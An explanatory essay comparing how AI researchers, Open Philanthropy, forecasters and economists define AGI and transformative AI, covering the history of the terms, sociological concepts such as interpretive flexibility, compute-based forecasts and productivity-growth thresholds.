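# What counts as AGI or transformative AI: how economists, engineers and lawmakers define the same milestones

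## Terms, communities and three ways definitions can differ

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI with the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. Transformative AI (TAI) is defined by the size of its effect on the world; the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had in mind a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI researchers, economists, forecasters, companies and lawmakers use these terms in research plans, growth models, surveys, contracts and bills, but define them differently. Some of the differences are harmless, and some make two statements impossible to compare.

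In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived." The same year, Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, said it was two to three years away, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Huang did not define AGI, and neither did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had made a similar claim, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. Hassabis defined AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He proposed an "Einstein Test" for it, which a system would pass by deriving general relativity after learning only what people knew in 1911.

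To find out whether Huang and Hassabis disagree, someone could avoid the word "AGI" and ask both whether an Astra with only the knowledge of 1911 would pass the test. If Huang says yes and Hassabis says no, they disagree about machines, and an experiment could prove one of them wrong. If both say no, they may agree about everything Astra can do, and their dates refer to two different events. Their public statements alone do not show which is the case.

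### Where the word came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security by Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland. Gubrud used the phrase, which did not catch on at the time, for systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and could be used in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind.

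The term came up again a few years later, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends for suggestions in "2002 or so"; Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, gives the date as 2001 and adds that he did not know of Gubrud's article. The obvious alternative was "strong AI", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term, but it implied that existing systems were "weak", and the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

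Goertzel had doubts about all three words in the new name. "General" was a problem because no real system will ever be good at everything, and "intelligence" because nobody has a clear idea what it means outside abstract mathematics.

The two founding definitions use different criteria. Gubrud's compares a machine with the human brain. The one in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, does not mention humans. It requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was built. A modest machine that kept learning could meet the book's definition but not Gubrud's, while a brilliant one that stopped learning on release might meet only Gubrud's.

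Usage has since drifted further, and Musser (2026) reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that many people now use the term to mean something closer to superhuman intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, objects that a system's level of ability is separate from its generality. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On that view, AGI arrived years before Astra. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, does not call the same models AGI because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to be trained on the whole internet first.

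### Interpretive flexibility

Sociologists of technology call this interpretive flexibility, the capacity of one object or term to mean different things to different groups, each of which can use it successfully. Pinch and Bijker (1984) illustrated it in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* with the penny-farthing, the Victorian bicycle with a very large front wheel.

The high-wheeler's pedals drove its front wheel directly. At a fixed rate of pedalling, speed was therefore proportional to the wheel's radius (v = ωr, with ω the wheel's angular velocity), and only a larger wheel could make the machine faster. At one turn a second, a 42-inch wheel gives about 12 km/h and a 56-inch wheel about 16. Riders who valued speed and daring wanted bigger wheels, and makers supplied them. The Rudge Ordinary of 1892, for example, had a 56-inch wheel. Women and elderly men objected that the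 machine threw its rider over the handlebars when it hit a stone. Their complaint led to designs with lower front wheels, saddles further back and less upright forks, such as the Xtraordinary of 1878 and Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879. Pinch and Bijker conclude that there were really two high-wheelers, a "macho machine" and an "unsafe machine".

Pinch and Bijker meant this as a strong claim. The sociologist Michael Mulkay had remarked that it is easy to show that television has different social meanings in different places, but much harder to show that people differ over what counts as a *working* television set. They answer that the bicycle meets the harder standard, since the two readings led to physically different machines. But their evidence also shows a limit to the claim. One of the riders they quote, a former enthusiast, admits that only the fairly young and athletic could manage a high-wheeler.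 The two groups disagreed about how much falling off mattered, but they could have agreed about how often it happened.

Arguments about AGI often follow this pattern. In 2023, a research team said it saw "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Aguilera Briones (2026) writes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that people largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) explicitly applies interpretive flexibility to AGI and links it to uncertainty about what AGI would be used for, which lets people present it as the answer to global problems and also as a threat to human existence. The comparison with the bicycle is imperfect because much of the talk about AGI concerns machines that do not exist yet. People could test their views of the penny-farthing by riding one, but experience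 has had less chance to rule out interpretations of AGI.

Flexibility can also end, a process Pinch and Bijker call closure. As a rough measure of how far closure has gone, they suggest counting the definitions and explanations that people still attach when they mention the thing. They warn that the count depends on context, since a handbook explains more than a research paper does. Careful writers still define AGI before using the term, which nobody does with "bicycle". Pinch and Bijker also describe "rhetorical closure", in which a supposedly decisive result ends a debate for the wider public while the specialists closest to it remain unconvinced. An announcement that AGI has arrived could have the same effect.

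### Boundary objects

Groups can work together without agreeing on what a word means. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, found this in the early history of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, and write that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation". Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist and heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum in 1908. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence on how environments shape the evolution of species. He needed help from amateur collectors, paid field hands, university administrators and a patron, and they cooperated even though few of them cared about his theory.

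They credit part of this to boundary objects, which are things that several groups can adapt to their own needs while all still recognising them. One example was the state of California. Collectors' maps of it showed trails and campsites, and biologists' maps showed zones of plant and animal life, but both used the same outline. A boundary object is loosely defined when groups share it and becomes more detailed when one group uses it for its own work.

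Star and Griesemer give strict methods as much credit as loose concepts, a point that later users of the idea tend to forget. Grinnell wrote exacting rules for how to collect, label and describe a specimen. A trapper who knew nothing of evolution could follow those rules and send in an animal that a biologist could use.

Star (2010), who had helped introduce the concept two decades earlier, lists its three components in *This is Not a Boundary Object*: interpretive flexibility, the needs and arrangements of the shared work, and the movement between a vague common form and precise local ones. She complained that readers had focused on flexibility and confused it with the movement. In the map example, flexibility means that a collector and a biologist understand "California" differently. Movement happens when the biologist goes from the bare outline to a detailed zone map, works with it, and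 returns with something the collector can use, such as a list of valleys to visit.

A word that everybody uses and nobody defines is a boundary object only if its users also have a job in common and their meanings overlap. Star, quoted in *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, calls the first condition an "information and work requirement". *How does HCI Understand Human Autonomy and Agency?* (2023) cites the example of "resilience" in sustainability studies, which failed to coordinate the different research communities because their understandings of it had too little in common. Even when a boundary object works, administrators and regulators often try to standardise it and make its vague and precise forms equivalent, as Star observes in a passage that Samuel Moore quotes. A lawmaker who wants to put "AGI" into a statute is in the same position.

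### Incommensurability

The pessimistic view is that AGI definitions are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. The term is most closely associated with Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962).

Kuhn took the term "incommensurable" from geometry. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because their ratio, the square root of two, is irrational, so no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. Kuhn applied the term to rival scientific theories whose basic terms classify things differently. Ptolemy's followers counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, while Copernicus's followers did the reverse. No simple substitution translates one vocabulary into the other, because changing the meaning of "planet" also changes what one can say about orbits, the earth and the heavens.

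Many critics took Kuhn to mean that nobody can compare such theories, and some added that he refuted this idea by explaining both sides in plain English. Kuhn replied that a person can learn a second vocabulary without being able to translate it term by term into the first. Incommensurability rules out an exact common unit, but it still allows comparison through approximations and shared observations. The diagonal of a square is incommensurable with its side, yet anyone can calculate how much longer it is to as many decimal places as they like. Similarly, astronomers of both schools could predict where Mars would be on a given night and check by looking.

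Opposite answers from two experts are not enough either. Kuhn describes a chemist and a physicist who were asked whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. The chemist said yes, because it behaves like one in the kinetic theory of gases, and the physicist said no, because it shows no molecular spectrum. Each could easily have understood the other's criterion, and the same may be true of Huang and Hassabis.

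### Three ways definitions can differ

Two definitions can set **different thresholds on one scale**. The body that keeps the world's aeronautical records puts the edge of space at 100 km, while the US armed forces put it at 50 miles, about 80 km. When Richard Branson flew to about 86 km in 2021, he reached space by the US definition but not by the other, and nobody disputed his altitude. Anyone who knows both thresholds can convert one claim into the other. Two forecasters whose definitions differ in this way can put their dates on one curve, and the stricter definition must have the later date.

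**Two definitions can use different quantities that an empirical model can link.** An earthquake's magnitude describes its size at the source, and its intensity describes the shaking and damage at a particular place. Seismologists estimate one from the other with models that account for distance, depth and soil. These models work, but their errors are sometimes large. In 1985 an earthquake off Mexico's Pacific coast wrecked parts of Mexico City, more than 300 km away, because the soft bed of an old lake amplified the waves. The reliability of such a model depends on the past cases used to fit it. Estimating an AI system's effect on economic growth from its test scores also requires a model, and there are far fewer past cases to fit it to.

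**Two definitions can lack a shared measure.** Suppose a timber company considers a forest lost when too little wood remains to be worth felling, while a community that buries its dead there considers it lost once someone has desecrated the graves. If a road is built through the burial ground but nearly every tree is left standing, the forest is lost only for the community. No survey could discover how many cubic metres of timber equal one grave, because no such fact exists. The two definitions can still be compared in some cases, since both would count a forest bulldozed to a bare plain as lost.

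Two definitions of AGI can measure different quantities that are still linked, as an earthquake's magnitude and intensity are. Aguilera Briones compares three well-known definitions: Google DeepMind's levels of performance and generality, a psychometric battery, and François Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system learns new skills. Aguilera Briones writes that these are "three quantities" and that no amount of progress in AI can be relied on to make them agree. The first claim is right, but the second does not follow from it. Testers can run a psychometric battery and a skill-learning test on the same fifty models and measure how closely the scores are correlated. If the correlation is strong, the choice between those two definitions hardly matters in practice.

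Aguilera Briones has a better argument for lasting disagreement, taken from the philosopher W. B. Gallie. Some concepts, such as "art" and "democracy", both describe and praise, and competent people go on disputing them even after all the facts are known. Calling a machine intelligent is partly an evaluation. If one person won't call a machine intelligent until it is conscious, and another will do so because of its exam results, there is no conversion between their measures to estimate. A practical check is to ask both sides what finding would change their view of how the two measures relate. If they can name one, they are in the same position as the seismologists and can try to estimate the conversion.

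### The parts of a milestone definition

Most definitions of AGI leave some of their terms unstated. Aguilera Briones notes that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices open: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions. Two collections of definitions show further choices. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) builds a score from ten broad abilities and separates human-level AI from AI that is merely valuable. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) opposes using the term as a research goal and includes a table of sample definitions from other writers.

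| Part | What the author of a definition must settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured | The quantity that counts as achievement | Chollet counts efficiency in learning new skills, not performance on familiar ones |
| Breadth | Which tasks count, and how heavily | *A Definition of AGI* gives each of its ten abilities 10% and leaves out physical tasks |
| Reference class | Which humans serve as the comparison | A well-educated adult, or, for Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, "the smartest humans" |
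| Threshold | How much is enough | Some tasks, almost all tasks, or every task |
| Cost and reliability | At what price, with what help, and how consistently | One expert survey requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than workers |
| Capability or effect | Whether it is enough that a system can do something, or whether the world must change | Gubrud's systems need only be usable; transformative AI must transform |
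| Certification | Who declares that a system has met the definition, and who may revise it | A company, a court, a panel, or nobody |

A small change to one part of a definition can change whether a system qualifies. For example, a definition might require a score of 80% overall, and a system might succeed at 95% of office tasks and 40% of physical ones. If office tasks make up nine tenths of the test, the system scores 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5% and passes. If the two kinds of task are weighted equally, the same system scores 67.5% and fails.

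*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) turns this observation into a formal rule. It replaces "A is AGI" with AGI(A | 𝒯, μ, Π, B), which holds only relative to a set of tasks and their distribution μ, a way of evaluating performance, and a budget of resources. Under this rule, a claim that leaves out the distribution is undefined rather than false. The paper also shows that a slight shift in the distribution can mean a system no longer counts as AGI. The demand that people state their terms is hard to fault, but the result is a weaker reason to think AGI an especially hopeless concept, since a small change can move borderline cases across the line in any category with a cut-off. Another result rules out a system certifying its own general intelligence from the inside. It leaves open whether general intelligence can be certified from outside, as a contract or regulator would require.

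That last part of a definition is most often missing. Aguilera Briones argues that a company that gains from a particular verdict may still have written a good test, but that its interest is relevant to whether the test is fit to be a public standard, just as it would be if a firm wrote its own safety code. This matters little for a remark at a product launch, but a great deal when the definition is a trigger, a condition in a contract or law that changes someone's rights or duties once it is met.

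## Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was about to make the risks of advanced AI one of its main causes. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained what the organisation meant by transformative AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016). No contract or law depended on the definition, and Karnofsky expected readers to judge for themselves whether such AI had arrived.

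Open Philanthropy had to compare causes that have little in common, such as AI, pandemics and immigration policy. It did this partly by asking how many people each cause affects and how deeply. It also practised "hits-based giving", which accepts many failures in exchange for a few very large successes, so Karnofsky wanted to know the largest impact each cause could have. For US policy, that was a change worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For AI, he looked for the most significant developments in history and chose the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

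He left out whether a machine could be conscious because it had no bearing on that comparison. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gives a similar account in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 interview by Daniel Filan. She said people kept raising questions like "what if it can't love?", and the staff could set these aside by using a term based on impact.

### Two definitions

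Under Karnofsky's Definition #1, AI is transformative if it "precipitates" a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. Because this left so much to judgment, he added a more detailed Definition #2, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

1. **Science:** AI systems could do everything human scientists do, without help, in developing another technology, and people eventually credit that technology as the main driver of a transition on the scale of Definition #1.
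2. **Jobs:** AI systems could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or earned over half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
3. **AI-centred technology:** A technology that itself consists largely of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of a transition on that scale.

Counting jobs and counting wages can give different answers. In a world of ten workers, six farmhands might earn $2,000 a year each and four clerks $20,000 each. Software that does all the clerks' work covers only 40% of the jobs but 87% of the wages ($80,000 of $92,000), so it qualifies on wages. Machines that do all the farm work cover 13% of the wages but 60% of the jobs, so they qualify on jobs. The list of tasks is fixed as of 2016, so AI could meet the jobs condition while nearly everyone still had a job, if people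 found new kinds of work after machines took over the old kinds.

Definition #1 is based on effects, since it requires the world to change. The jobs condition is based on capability, so a system could meet it before being put to work. The science condition mixes the two, because it combines an ability with a judgement that people make only later. The condition on AI-centred technology is based on effects.

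Karnofsky acknowledges that "neither of the two definitions strictly implies the other", though he thought that anything meeting the second would quite likely meet the first. For example, if AI could do most jobs cheaply but governments banned its use, it would meet only Definition #2. If AI tools helped physicists build cheap fusion reactors that remade the world economy, but could not do the physicists' work alone, AI might meet only Definition #1.

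Even when AI meets both, it may do so years apart. For example, a system that can do most of the tasks on the 2016 list might appear in 2030, but firms, hospitals and courts might take until 2055 to reorganise around it. Predicting the second date from the first requires a model of prices, laws and habits, which testing the system can't provide.

### When does AI "precipitate" a transition?

In that example, AI precipitates the transition in 2030 if "precipitates" refers to the arrival of the cause, and in 2055 if the transition itself must have happened. Luke Muehlhauser, also of Open Philanthropy, raises a third possibility in a footnote to *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (Muehlhauser, 2019). The organisation thought developments in AI might have more or less "locked in" the impact within its forecast period, though it did not necessarily expect the impact itself to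 have happened by then. Similarly, the industrial revolution's eventual effects may have been almost guaranteed by 1810, when most of them were still to come.

World output first grew by more than 3% a year shortly after 1900, according to the data in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021). In 1810, that growth was still about ninety years away, and people would have had no obvious way to tell whether it was already inevitable.

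Karnofsky based his predictions on Definition #2 and wrote of when transformative AI would be "developed", which suggests he was forecasting when the AI system would exist. A forecast for 2036 could then be correct even if the world economy were still growing at its usual 3%. But only the jobs condition could be checked when the system was developed, because the other two depend on what later causes a historic transition.

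### Broader than AGI, with one exception

Karnofsky compared his term with Wikipedia's definition of AGI at the time, a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. He meant transformative AI to be, "for the most part", less restrictive. For example, a system that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might be transformative without being AGI, because it could speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did yet be useless at many things people do easily.

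He had two reasons for including such systems. Their risks and benefits might differ from those of a machine with every human ability, and still deserve attention. Including them also affected the forecast, because an event that can happen in several ways is at least as likely as any one of them. This let him use a survey about a stricter milestone, machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of that by 2024, which suggested at least as high a chance for his looser milestone. But he gave the survey little weight because he thought most people had answered without careful thought.

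The words "for the most part" are needed because a machine that could perform any intellectual task for a million dollars an hour would be AGI by Wikipedia's definition, but it would fail the jobs condition and might change very little. A machine can count as transformative AI with fewer abilities than AGI requires, but its price must be low enough or its effects large enough.

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, but he was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put it at 1% or more. His estimate relied heavily on long discussions with three AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He described them as close friends who were relatively junior and not a representative sample. For comparison, he gave no more than a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat over the same period.

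In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky argues that a 20-year horizon is urgent for a philanthropist because new fields and institutions take so long to grow. Cotra told Filan that if transformative AI had seemed 40 to 80 years away, Open Philanthropy would have put more into slow, broad projects, such as work with high-school students, and would have talked much less about AI. That choice depended on whether transformative AI had an appreciable chance of arriving in the next 10 to 20 years, so a rough definition was good enough.

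Open Philanthropy did not always keep transformative AI separate from AGI. Its 2024 guide to its staff's writings described transformative AI as "systems that could match or surpass human intelligence" and dramatically alter the course of civilisation. Its 2016 definition had avoided comparing AI with humans.

### Confusion with the "fourth industrial revolution"

By 2019, Muehlhauser had found that most people who didn't already know Open Philanthropy's work misunderstood the definition. He partly blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually refers to a much smaller change.

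To show how large a change he had in mind, Muehlhauser plotted six measures across recorded history. His earlier report on the industrial revolution lists them as life expectancy at birth, GDP per capita, the percentage of people in extreme poverty, the energy each person captures per day, war-making capacity, and the percentage of people living in a democracy. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than anything else in the data, including the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, and the supposed second and third industrial revolutions.

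This corrects the misunderstanding about scale, but Muehlhauser does not specify how many of the six measures AI would have to change, or by how much. He left out subjective and social well-being because he could find no usable long-run figures for them. The agricultural revolution, the other half of Karnofsky's comparison, is missing because most of it took place before recorded history.

### From a historical comparison to a growth rate

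Forecasters needed a numerical threshold for transformative AI, and Cotra chose a tenfold increase in the growth rate of the world economy. At that rate, the economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

The growth rate is a better measure here than total growth. At 3% a year, the world economy grows more than tenfold in 80 years (1.03⁸⁰ ≈ 10.6). Growth had never reached that rate before the twentieth century, so 80 years at 3% multiplies output by more than the 80 years usually assigned to the industrial revolution did. The industrial revolution stands out because growth sped up. In Davidson's data, the rate first passed 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, and another tenfold increase would bring it to 30%.

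Doubling every two and a half years means growing by about 32% a year (2^(1/2.5) ≈ 1.32). Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, summarises Cotra's threshold as roughly 20–30%, and defines "explosive growth" as more than 30%. A year of 25% growth could therefore meet Cotra's threshold, as Davidson summarises it, without counting as explosive growth, but this difference is harmless.

A growth threshold does not give a date, so Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, turned to computing power, whose price she could project. She estimated how much it would take to train a "transformative model", a single AI model that would cause the acceleration in growth if people used copies of it everywhere. She reasoned that a program would be enough if it could do a remote employee's work as well, as cheaply and as quickly as a person, so the human brain was a reasonable guide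 to the model's size.

Her central estimate for the brain was about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) per second. She allowed the model ten times as much. It could be somewhat less capable than a person, but engineers' designs also tend to be less efficient than those of evolution. Her main formula for the cost of training was:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

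F is the computation the model uses per second of its own experience, and P is the number of its parameters, or adjustable values. H is the "effective horizon", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has improved the model. Training requires K × P^α such horizons, where K and α are estimated from theory and existing models.

H was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible, and going from a second to a year multiplies the required computation by about 32 million. Mostly for this reason, her median estimates under this approach ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Cotra combined these estimates with others based on human lifetimes, the genome and evolution, and projected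 when someone could afford the computation. Davidson reports the result as a probability of about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100.

The model defines the milestone by growth, but its date is an estimate of when someone could afford to train a program of roughly human ability. It assumes that such a program would transform the economy. This is the best-known forecast of transformative AI, and it is based on the size of the human brain, although the term was designed to avoid comparisons with the human mind. Cotra told Filan that the real date could be earlier if several specialised programs did the job together, or later if developers lacked the right training data.

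In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her 50% date from the 2050s to 2040 and gave a 35% chance by 2036. She had partly changed her mind about what would be enough, and now thought that automating most machine-learning research might be. A forecast can therefore move by years because the forecaster decides that less capable machines would be enough, even if she expects the same machines at the same dates. According to Astral Codex Ten, the original forecast is no longer plausible.

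Davidson asked whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss Cotra's probabilities. In the most comprehensive survey he could find, experts expected output per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100, and every one of them thought it 90% likely that growth would stay below 5%. These forecasts seemed to give such a reason, but the survey had not prompted the experts to consider advanced AI.

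Davidson's main argument for faster growth rests on a feedback loop. For most of history, new ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. If AI systems could replace human workers and researchers, extra output could pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas, and growth could accelerate again. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. Economists could also use a growth rate in their own models, and several reviewed the report, including Benjamin Jones, who called it balanced and thought-provoking.

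The number doesn't cover everything Open Philanthropy cared about. In *Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking so far*, Muehlhauser describes a worst case in which the United States and Russia automate key parts of their nuclear command with narrow AI systems, which then cause an unintended nuclear war. He counts this as an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, but it would not meet a test based on faster growth because the world economy would shrink.

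### Levels of transformative AI

Other writers used the term differently. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) compares four definitions. One requires "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Another does not mention impact and covers AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. Consultants and the White House were also describing AI as already "transforming" business and American life.

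Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone divide transformative AI into three levels. At every level, the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources available. The levels differ in how extreme the change is and how much of life it affects.

| Level | Change the AI could bring about | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one area such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
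| Transformative | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Change that is also extreme enough to radically alter measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

This distinction addresses the confusion Muehlhauser had complained of, because it separates the prediction that AI will matter as much as electricity from the prediction that it will bring a second industrial revolution. Measures of well-being can fall as well as rise, so a nuclear war caused by AI would count as radical even though it would fail the growth test.

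The levels also avoid the trouble with "precipitates", since a system qualifies once it has the *potential* to cause the change. But Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone accept that nobody can be certain in advance what change a system will bring, and they expect claims about levels to be highly subjective. They also call the middle level "transformative AI", while Karnofsky's concept belongs at the top level. A forecast of "transformative AI by 2036" is therefore a much stronger claim under his definition than under theirs.

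## How economists adopted and changed "transformative AI"

Open Philanthropy wanted a term to help it choose between causes, while academic economists wanted one they could use in a model. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, the economist Anton Korinek acknowledged that both enthusiasts and critics were deeply uncertain about when such AI might arrive, but he thought the potential consequences were large enough for economists to analyse it anyway.

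In late 2024 Korinek drafted a research agenda with Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) kept Karnofsky's comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions but added that the change would take much less time. They listed seven groups of indicators, from computing power and energy use to wages, interest rates and the income gap between countries, and doubted that any one of them would have a sharp boundary. They also saw a problem with measuring AI by the share of human tasks it can do, because the list of tasks changes as machines take them over. They guessed that machines have already automated more than 80% of what people did for a living in 1800.

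### A threshold for productivity growth

The next year, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) set a numerical threshold in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*. They define the term by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined inputs of labour and capital. According to a summary by the technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger, AI is transformative if it raises TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical average. The paper also appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, in November 2026.

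If a bakery doubles its ovens and its bakers and sells twice as much bread, its TFP stays the same. If it bakes 10% more bread with the same ovens and bakers, its TFP rises by 10%. For a whole economy, economists subtract the contributions of capital and labour from growth and treat the remainder as TFP growth:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × labour growth)

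RAND, an American research institute, describes this remainder as the generally preferred proxy for technological progress. It is helpful for studying AI because building data centres raises GDP whether or not the AI inside them is useful. Suppose capital earns 40% of income, and a construction boom makes the capital stock grow by 10% in a year instead of 2%. Output growth rises by 3.2 percentage points (0.4 × 8), but TFP growth doesn't change.

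Like Karnofsky's, the definition does not compare AI with the human mind. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI could speed up growth by making new goods and production processes possible, by making cognitive labour much more abundant relative to other inputs, or by creating new kinds of economic organisation. A set of narrow systems could in principle do any of these.

TFP has weaknesses as a test, however. It is a remainder that contains everything the measures of capital and labour miss, including statistical errors, so a rise in TFP does not show that AI is the cause. Statisticians would also need several years of data to tell a lasting acceleration from a rebound after a recession. Some of AI's benefits may never appear in the figures. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, expect signs of transformation to be hard to see in current statistics, which measure free digital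 services and quality improvements poorly.

### Comparing 3% with 30%

The threshold depends on the historical average. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts postwar TFP growth in the United States at about 1% a year, which makes the threshold 3 to 5%. That is far below the 30% output growth that Davidson called explosive. An economy growing at 2.5% a year doubles in about 28 years, and one growing at 30% doubles in about 2.6 years.

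But TFP growth of 3% produces more than 3% output growth, because a more productive economy also builds more capital. In a standard growth model, capital eventually grows as fast as output, and the formula above becomes:

output growth = (TFP growth ÷ labour's share of income) + labour growth

Korinek and colleagues assume that labour earns 60% of income and that the labour force grows by 0.33% a year. With those figures, the model gives the following conversions:

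| TFP growth per year | Long-run output growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (historical average) | 2.0% | 35 years |
| 3% (three times the average) | 5.3% | 13 years |
| 5% (five times the average) | 8.7% | 8 years |
| 18% | 30% | 2.6 years |

On this conversion, the economists' threshold is much lower than Cotra's. Output would have to grow about three to four times as fast as before, rather than ten times. The economists' threshold is closer to the middle level that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed, which they compared with electricity and expected to produce a widespread rise in productivity.

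The conversion assumes that labour keeps 60% of income, so it fails in the case that matters most to forecasters of explosive growth, where machines do all the work and capital earns all the income. If the stock of machines then grows by 30% a year, output also grows by 30%, and the TFP formula attributes all of that growth to capital. TFP growth is therefore zero, and the economy would fail the economists' test even though its output doubled every 2.6 years.

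This is an extreme case, but growth through more machines is a serious possibility. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) finds that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, since machines could build more machines. TFP would probably rise as well, because firms save money when they replace expensive labour with cheaper machines, and a chip factory that gets more computing power out of the same inputs has become more productive. Still, a growth rate of 30% alone doesn't show whether AI has met the TFP definition.

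Trammell and Korinek instead use "transformative AI" to mean systems that can automate essentially all work. Korinek has therefore helped write both a definition based on what AI can do and one based on its effect on productivity. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) is stricter still and requires unaided machines to do every economically valuable task better than humans. It quotes Karnofsky's definition as if it meant the same thing, then places the bar for transformative AI somewhat above AGI, although Karnofsky had wanted a term that was mostly less demanding than AGI.

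### The "country of geniuses"

Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek used another description of transformative AI for the NBER conference they organised at Stanford on 18 and 19 September 2025 (NBER, 2025). Brynjolfsson asked the participants to "suspend disbelief" and assume that the world had something like a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The three organisers explain in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that this means millions of systems, each at least as good as the most brilliant people at almost every kind of thinking, and 10 to 100 times as fast. Each author had to work out what such a technology would mean for one area of economics.

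The assignment needed a definition based on capability. Defining transformative AI as AI that triples total factor productivity (TFP) growth would have meant assuming the answer to one of the main questions, whether very capable AI would speed up growth at all.

The economists did not have to agree on a forecast either. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge "significant uncertainty" about the timing and feasibility of such AI, and consider it worth studying because its probability is above zero. The conference volume contains sixteen studies on subjects including competition, taxation, scientific method and how people might find meaning without work. Charles Jones, for example, estimates in his baseline case that society should spend around 16% of GDP a year on reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity.

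The papers do not all assume the same technology. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025), who had reviewed Davidson's report, examines how far AI could speed up research. His answer depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress. Even with unlimited machine intelligence, progress would be limited because experiments take time, regulators have to approve products and people have to adopt them.

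To see how such bottlenecks work, suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with six years of analysis followed by four years of trials. Geniuses who did the analysis instantly would cut the total to four years, and making them cleverer would not help. A less brilliant system that worked ten times as fast as people, but could do nine of the ten years' work, would cut the total to 1.9 years (0.9 for its share and 1 for the rest). Similarly, Jones finds that covering a broad range of tasks matters more than superhuman ability at a few.

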